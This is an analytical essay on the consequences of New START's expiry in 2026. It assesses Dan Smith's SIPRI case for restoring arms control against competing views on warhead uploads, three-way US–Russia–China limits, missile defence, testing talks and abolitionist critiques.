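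Chatham House's *The US and Russia’s nuclear weapons treaty is set to expire* (2026) had warned that for the first time since the early 1970s there would be no binding limits and no new agreement under negotiation. Ten months later this was still the case. On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and China's President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that they set no timetable and announced no arms control talks. The next day Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergey Ryabkov, said there were no grounds to expect formal talks, either with the United States alone or with China as well, according to Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026). He allowed that the summit might bring a detailed discussion closer.

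Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, called the promise useful but "woefully insufficient". In the association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), he points out that the three countries have had a formal dialogue on nuclear matters with Britain and France since 2010, but that it has produced no tangible results on arms control.

### How much does the loss of New START matter?

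Smith had left SIPRI by the time New START expired. Just before the expiry, his successor, Haggag, wrote for the institute and predicted that bilateral arms control would be suspended for a long time, perhaps indefinitely. He expected more nuclear weapons, less reliable information about them and more worst-case planning, with particular dangers for Europe.

New START had stopped providing much of its information before it expired. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic, Russia refused to let them resume in 2022, and data exchanges ended in 2023. By 2026 the numerical limits were nearly all that remained. When the treaty expired, those limits ended too, and inspections and data exchanges could no longer be restored simply by ending Russia's suspension of the treaty.

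The Federation of American Scientists has estimated how many warheads each country could now add to its strategic forces from storage.

| Additional warheads | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | up to 400 | about 400 |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 400–500 (800–900 in theory) | 200–300 |
| Bombers | hundreds, from up to 800 available | hundreds |

If both countries loaded as many weapons as they could, their deployed forces might nearly double. The Federation considers this highly unlikely. Bombers could receive their weapons within days or weeks, but loading the submarines would take many months, and adding warheads to the land-based missiles would strain a modernisation programme that is already late.

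Mark Schneider, a former Pentagon official at the National Institute for Public Policy, thinks the United States should use this freedom. In *No Extension of the New START Treaty?*, Schneider (2026) defends Trump's refusal on the grounds that Russia had violated the treaty, that its offer included no verification, and that the limits did not account for China. He adds that only the United States had to reduce its deployed forces when the treaty took effect, because Russia was already below the limits. He argues that without inspections Russia could have secretly loaded many extra warheads, and he thinks it probably did.

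Smith's point about verification is serious, because a promise nobody can check is worth much less than a treaty with inspectors. But the State Department found no large-scale breach, which is evidence against extensive secret loading. That evidence is not conclusive, because American monitoring by then relied on satellites and other remote methods.

Lavrov's statement suggests that the United States has lost little so far by refusing Russia's offer, since Russia has declared restraint without an American promise in return. But Russia has made that restraint conditional on American restraint, so if the United States deploys more warheads, as Schneider wants, it will probably face a larger deployed Russian force too. Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START, warned the Senate in February that Russia could quickly pull ahead in such a buildup. Schneider cites estimates that the United States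 could eventually deploy about 3,570 strategic warheads, compared with Russia's 2,475. Both could be right if Russia can add warheads faster at first but the United States can eventually deploy more.

In *The end of New Start won't trigger a new arms race*, Mary Dejevsky, a columnist for the Independent, expected no early arms race. She argued that new weapons had overtaken the old limits and that satellites now let everyone see what everyone else was doing. But satellites cannot show how many warheads a missile carries, so her second argument fails for what New START mainly limited. She was writing while the United States was reportedly discussing a temporary extension, and she saw some value in one.

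Her forecast has held up so far, but ten months is a short test because large changes to the missile force take longer. The forecast is also less contentious than it sounds. CSIS's *Three Truths About the End of New START* also argues that the treaty's expiry need not lead to an arms race, and RAND's *New START’s Expiration Will Make the World Less Safe* (2026) argues that the world will be less safe even without one.

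Baev was more dismissive of New START than he had been of the INF Treaty. In *Lamentations for the New START Treaty are immaterial*, Baev (2026) calls it a "false promise" that had not slowed Russia's modernisation or stopped Putin from making nuclear threats. It also did not cover Russia's non-strategic warheads or the Oreshnik, an intermediate-range missile that Russia has fired at Ukraine. All of this is true, but most of it concerns things that New START was never meant to do. The treaty was meant to cap deployed strategic warheads, and both countries stayed at or close to the cap until the end, even during a war in Europe and with relations at their worst in decades.

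Haggag also expected New START's expiry to damage the NPT, under which most states forgo nuclear weapons and five nuclear-armed states commit to pursuing disarmament. Smith had predicted in 2018 that the decay of US–Russian arms control would put more pressure on that bargain. In May 2026 the NPT Review Conference ended without an agreed outcome document for the third time in a row. In SIPRI's June release, Haggag called this "another blow" to the treaty.

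The failure fits Smith's prediction but is weak evidence for it. By his count, five of the first nine Review Conferences failed to agree on a final document. The fifth failure came in 2015, when New START was working and the main obstacle was a proposed zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East. Two more conferences have failed since then, bringing the total to seven out of eleven. A better sign of damage would be a non-nuclear state deciding to build its own weapons. Haggag wrote in February that debates about doing so were growing in Japan, Poland, South Korea and Ukraine.

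## Smith's case for restoring arms control, and the objections to it

Smith made his fullest argument for arms control in the opening chapter of the 2025 Yearbook, written early that year. He reasons that nobody could sensibly start a nuclear war, but one might still begin by accident, and new technology is adding to this danger. He concludes that limiting the number of weapons will no longer be enough. He also thinks that only the United States, Russia and China, acting together, can reduce the world's arsenals much further.

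Smith words his warning more cautiously in the chapter than in SIPRI's publicity for it. There he wrote that the risks of the new arms race are "likely to be more diverse and more serious" than those of the last one. SIPRI's June release quotes him as saying that the race "carries much more risk and uncertainty than the last one", without the "likely".

### Could anyone rationally start a nuclear war?

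Smith says there are "no credible circumstances in which it makes rational sense to launch a nuclear war", because starting one would be self-destruction even for a government that is losing a conventional war or believes it has a comprehensive technological lead. The remaining risk is a nuclear war that nobody intended.

Smith's example is the Soviet false alarm of September 1983, which came a few weeks after Soviet air defences had shot down a Korean airliner. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, did not fully trust the warning software, and an attack with only five missiles made no sense to him, so he did not pass the warning on as genuine. Smith writes that this saved humanity, but concedes that Petrov's superiors might not have retaliated even if they had received the warning. The incident therefore shows that a false alarm can come within a few decisions of war, but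 not how likely the remaining decisions were to go wrong.

Smith's premise is most convincing for an all-out attack. A government might instead use one or two small weapons on a battlefield and bet that its opponent would rather stop than escalate. Whether that bet is rational depends partly on whose interests count. Suppose a ruler expects defeat to mean losing power and probably dying, and thinks a single nuclear strike has a 60 per cent chance of freezing the war and a 40 per cent chance of starting a full exchange. The strike would be a terrible gamble for the country, but a ruler who cares only about surviving may prefer it to defeat.

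Smith could answer that nobody can know such odds, and that the enemy, not the ruler, would decide whether the war stayed limited. Both are good reasons not to start a nuclear war, but even if starting one is always irrational, a leader who thinks otherwise could still do so deliberately.

The US Defense Department is now planning more openly for limited nuclear use. Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) describes revisions that would give tactical weapons and limited strikes a larger role. Elbridge Colby, the department's head of policy, said in August that he wanted to offer the president "credible, rational nuclear options", which is almost the reverse of Smith's sentence. Admiral Richard Correll, who heads US Strategic Command, said the purpose was to make adversaries less willing to consider using nuclear weapons in a regional war. Even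 a government that never meant to use such weapons would want its enemies to believe it might, so the plans do not prove that American leaders reject Smith's premise, but they make it harder to treat deliberate use as a remote possibility.

Plans for small strikes also weaken Petrov's reasoning that he could dismiss five missiles because no sensible attacker would send so few. An officer who knows that the other side has prepared for limited strikes has less reason to dismiss a small number on the screen. Colby's options are meant for regional crises, so five long-range missiles would still be a strange way to begin. Even so, Smith separates deliberate from accidental war more sharply than the evidence supports, since preparing for deliberate war can make accidental war more likely.

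### New technology, and what governments can count

When President Reagan proposed a missile shield in 1983, he hoped that Americans would no longer have to depend on the threat of retaliation. The technology fell far short. In the past decade American governments mainly justified missile defence as protection against small forces such as North Korea's, and still relied on retaliation to deter Russia and China. In January 2025 Trump returned to Reagan's idea and ordered a shield against any foreign aerial attack, which his administration now calls Golden Dome.

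Smith objects that such a shield would free its owner from deterrence. This is hard to reconcile with his first premise, that starting a nuclear war would be self-destruction, because it would no longer be so for a country with that shield. He can hold both views only if no real shield will be good enough, but a leader may believe that one is, or a rival may fear it. He comes close to saying this when he notes that nobody has tested these systems against a real long-range attack and advises caution about the more ambitious claims for them. On this reading, the danger comes from overconfidence and from the new weapons that rivals build in response.

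Rose Gottemoeller, the New START negotiator, supports missile defences against a limited attack meant to coerce the United States, but opposes a comprehensive shield as a waste of money that would fuel an arms race (*New START ends. But a one-year extension could bring many benefits*, 2026). The distinction is sensible, though Russian or Chinese planners who see the first interceptors enter service cannot be sure how far the United States will go. Gottemoeller suggests that governments tell one another what they are building and why, without negotiating a new ABM Treaty.

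Smith's warning about submarines is more speculative. Missile submarines are hard to find in the ocean, so a government can expect them to survive a surprise attack and retaliate. Quantum sensors, which can detect extremely faint signals, might make them easier to find. A government that feared losing its submarines would have more reason to fire early in a crisis. Smith says it is too soon to know the full effect of quantum technology. For the claim about submarines he cites only an article in *Popular Mechanics*, which is thin evidence for a change that would upset half a century of nuclear planning.

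Smith worries that AI could speed up decisions until someone in Petrov's position has no time to doubt the machine, or no part in the decision at all. He also says that AI and quantum tools could strengthen arms control by helping governments monitor compliance, a point that SIPRI left out of the June release. According to Chatham House's summary, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. Such a pledge addresses only part of Smith's concern, because a person may still have to make the final decision in a few minutes, with a computer's summary as the only evidence.

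Smith concludes from these developments that "the old largely numerical formulas of arms control will no longer suffice". It will be harder to tell who is ahead in a race over software, satellites and sensors than in one over missiles. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergey Ryabkov, made a related point in November 2026, telling reporters that it would be rash to reduce security to nuclear weapons alone now that new kinds of arms have appeared, according to Kommersant.

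Governments can count weapons much more easily than they can check software. A satellite can photograph a missile silo, but it cannot show how well a submarine detector works or what an algorithm will recommend. The Federation of American Scientists describes a proposal in which states would verify limits without inspectors, using satellites and other remote sensing to count missile launchers and track bombers. Such agreements would rely even more on counting than New START, whose inspectors could look at individual missiles.

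So the new technologies may be a reason to keep counting what can be counted and to deal with the rest through talks and rules of conduct. Smith does not rule this out, since he says only that the old formulas will not suffice. But the largest gap in his case is that he proposes no limit on missile defence, submarine detection or military AI, which he thinks have made the old limits inadequate.

### The three-way problem

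Smith sees some merit in the American demand that China join future talks, because China's arsenal is growing. But he warns that reaching a balanced agreement, already complicated between two sides, becomes "fiendish" with three. He expects the United States to refuse to accept a large disadvantage against Russia and China combined. Russia and China will probably refuse to be counted as one side, or to let the United States have a large advantage over either of them alone.

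Some hypothetical caps show why. They apply to each country's military stockpile, so that China's stored warheads count the same way as everyone else's. The 1,550 figure comes from New START, which applied it only to deployed strategic warheads.

| Hypothetical cap on usable warheads | United States | Russia | China | Russia and China together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal caps | 1,550 | 1,550 | 1,550 | 3,100 |
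| United States matches both rivals | 2,150 | 1,550 | 600 | 2,150 |
| Shared disadvantage | 1,550 | 1,100 | 1,100 | 2,200 |

Under equal caps, Russia and China could together have twice as many warheads as the United States. If China has 600 warheads, about what Kristensen and colleagues estimate it has today, and Russia has 1,550, the United States would need 2,150 to match their combined total. That is 39 per cent more than Russia and more than three and a half times as many as China. If Russia insisted on equality with the United States, and the United States insisted on equality with both rivals together, no set of numbers would satisfy them while China had any warheads.

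Smith's condition is looser than equality, because he says only that each country will refuse to be *seriously* outweighed. The last row spreads the disadvantage evenly. Russia and China each have about 30 per cent fewer warheads than the United States, which has about 30 per cent fewer than the two combined. All three might tolerate that in principle. But the United States and Russia would have to cut their present stockpiles by well over half while China nearly doubled its own, and Washington is not seeking that outcome.

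Governments have agreed on unequal limits before. Smith cites the naval treaty of 1922, which capped the total tonnage of the largest warships in five navies. Britain and the United States received about 500,000 tons each, Japan 300,000, and France and Italy about 200,000 each. Japan accepted three-fifths of the American figure, a bigger gap than in the last row of the table. But Smith thinks the parallel is limited, because the five countries had just won a war as allies. Today China and the United States are adversaries, Russia and the United States alternate between hostility and limited cooperation, and China and Russia mostly cooperate but have different aims. An American concession to one could therefore strengthen the other.

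The other nuclear-armed states further complicate arms control. Russia might want to count British and French weapons with the American ones. Smith can also imagine the United States bringing up North Korea's arsenal and China bringing up India's, which would then involve Pakistan.

Yet the next cuts may not need to include all three countries. The United States and Russia could each halve their stockpiles and still have roughly three times as many usable warheads as China has now. Chatham House warns that making China's participation a precondition could result in no limits at all. American and Russian cuts would also come closer to meeting China's usual condition for joining, which is that the two larger powers reduce first. Smith's case is stronger if he means that Washington will not accept deep cuts while China is still building, but that is a judgement about American politics and does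 not follow from the warhead numbers.

Advocates of a larger American force draw a different conclusion from the same numbers. They argue that Russia and China could act together, or one could exploit an American war with the other, so the United States would need enough surviving weapons to deter both. In late 2023 the Strategic Posture Commission, a bipartisan body reporting to Congress, recommended a range of options for expanding the arsenal. The idea has had support beyond Republican hawks. Pranay Vaddi, an arms control official in the Biden White House, said in 2024 that the country might need to deploy more weapons in the coming years if its rivals did not change course.

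The number of additional weapons the United States needs depends on what they are for. To threaten retaliation, it needs enough weapons that would survive an attack to devastate either rival, which doesn't require adding a warhead for every one they add. But if it wants to destroy enemy missiles before launch, each new Chinese silo is another target. Planners call this damage limitation, and the Arms Control Association says it has historically driven arms racing. NBC News has reported that the Pentagon's current review will give it less weight. If so, the case for expansion is weaker, and the three-way problem is easier because the United States would have less need to match its rivals' combined total.

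Supporters of expansion reply that strategic superiority makes smaller nuclear threats believable and keeps an enemy from escalating. Neither that theory nor the Pentagon's apparent alternative, limited options without superiority, has been tested in a nuclear war. The practical objection to expansion is that Russia and China can respond. The Federation of American Scientists points out that if the United States and Russia both added warheads, each would have hundreds more aimed at it.

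### Smith's remedies, and what governments have tried

Smith's first suggestion was to take Trump's talk of nuclear reductions seriously. He acknowledged that the president might fail, might not be sincere, or might have in mind something that Russia and China could never accept. But he thought an American president who so openly wanted cuts might reopen the subject.

Trump put nuclear weapons on the agenda of the Shenzhen summit in November 2026. The leaders' joint text, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), gives the subject two sentences, after points on UN reform, petroleum products and the International Criminal Court. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports Trump as saying that when he asks China to stop building, it asks whether he will give up 2,000 weapons, and that this would be hard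 for him. It also reports that Xi's published remarks left out China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it negotiates.

An omission from one statement may mean nothing, and Trump's account suggests that China still wants American cuts first. *Trump invokes Yalta talks as he outlines vision* (Abdalla, 2026) reports that Trump cast doubt the day after the summit on whether the United States would reduce its arsenal. Smith was right not to dismiss Trump's interest in advance, but nearly two years into Trump's term it has produced no limits or negotiations. Haggag predicted something like this for SIPRI in February, doubting that Trump's personal deal-making suited the slow, technical work of a treaty.

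The rest of Smith's programme is more modest. He wants the public to understand nuclear risks again after 35 years of little attention, and he wants governments to train more diplomats in arms control. Governments could then begin with hotlines, transparency, no-first-use pledges and nuclear-weapon-free zones, which he calls "guardrails against disaster". In time, an informed public would press the three powers to reduce their arsenals.

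Hotlines require the least trust, since their purpose is to let enemies talk. Chatham House recommends more of them, such as between the United States and China and between Russia and the European nuclear powers. But a hotline would have helped Petrov's superiors only if they had believed the American at the other end. Regular talks between officials before a crisis would make such a call more likely to be believed.

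Those talks have proved easy to interrupt. China and the United States discussed nuclear arms control in November 2023, but China declined to continue because of American arms sales to Taiwan. Russia likewise refuses to separate arms control from its wider quarrel with Washington. Even a measure that requires neither trust nor a treaty therefore depends on both governments keeping it separate from their other disputes.

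A government can be transparent without anyone else's agreement by publishing the size of its arsenal, but Britain and France have recently chosen to publish less. A government can also train diplomats on its own. The Federation of American Scientists notes, however, that funding cuts at the State Department and two other agencies have left the United States less able to negotiate a new agreement, even if relations with Russia improved.

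A country can easily pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, but it is hard to convince others that it will keep its word. China has long had such a pledge, and it was more convincing when China kept its warheads apart from its missiles, because other countries could see that it was not ready to fire first. The new emphasis on limited options would make any American pledge harder to believe. Nuclear-weapon-free zones do not depend on trust among the great powers, but they require treaties, and they mainly bind countries that have no nuclear weapons.

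Public pressure is the weakest part of the plan. Smith does not explain how it would influence Putin or Xi, neither of whom risks losing an election over nuclear policy.

Nuclear testing is the issue on which governments have come closest to practical steps. In May 2026 France, Britain and the United States proposed that the five nuclear powers recognised by the NPT discuss better ways to detect tests of any size. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) describes a quiet meeting of the five in New York that October, and separate talks between the United States and China on the Chinese build-up and an alleged Chinese test in 2020. CNN reported that the two countries had discussed visiting each other's test sites and that China had proposed exchanging visits to weapons laboratories. Chinese officials denied proposing the laboratory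 visits.

At a public event on 8 October, the State Department's arms control chief, Christopher Yeaw, accused China and Russia of conducting secret nuclear tests. Several diplomats found the event confrontational. The US mission had promoted it by calling the norm against testing an illusion.

Gottemoeller suggests a better way to handle such accusations. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists visited each other's test sites and measured nuclear explosions together, to work out how each side could monitor the other. She proposes a new version without nuclear explosions, in which scientists would take measurements of experiments too small to start a self-sustaining chain reaction. China could take part, and she thinks it is more open to discussing risks than to accepting limits. This is more promising than most of Smith's own list, because the countries would collect the evidence together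 and would not have to trust one another's word.

Daryl Kimball goes further in the Arms Control Association's journal and asks all five to freeze the size of their nuclear forces and add no warheads to existing missiles and bombers. Satellites could verify much of the freeze but little of the pledge not to add warheads. China would also have to accept a stockpile about one-sixth the size of America's while it waited for the others to negotiate cuts, so it has an obvious reason to refuse.

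### The abolitionist objection

Ray Acheson, of the disarmament campaign Reaching Critical Will, thinks restoring arms control is the wrong goal. Acheson (2026), in *No More New START*, argues that the Obama administration conceded too much to get New START ratified. To win the Senate's consent, it agreed to a huge programme to modernise American nuclear weapons. The treaty has expired but the programme continues, and the United States spent about $56.8 billion on nuclear weapons in 2024. Acheson wants whatever comes next to advance "disarmament, not arms control", and wants every nuclear-armed state to join the treaty that bans nuclear weapons.

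The point about the bargain is good, and Smith's chapter does not address it. Politicians may accept limits because they have secured the weapons that remain, and those weapons then last for decades. Still, much of the US arsenal was ageing, so the United States would probably have replaced a large part of it without New START. Acheson also says that the treaty led to an expansion of nuclear arsenals, but that confuses newer weapons with more weapons. American and Russian strategic forces shrank under New START, and most of the recent growth in usable warheads has been in China, which the treaty never covered.

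Smith and Acheson both want far fewer nuclear weapons, but they disagree about who can bring that about. The ban's supporters are mostly small and medium powers. Smith values their cooperation on many problems, including climate change, but doubts that they can restart nuclear reductions without the three largest nuclear powers. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined the ban, which supports his doubt. Acheson also recommends that Russia and the United States keep to New START's limits while they negotiate disarmament, which partly concedes the point.
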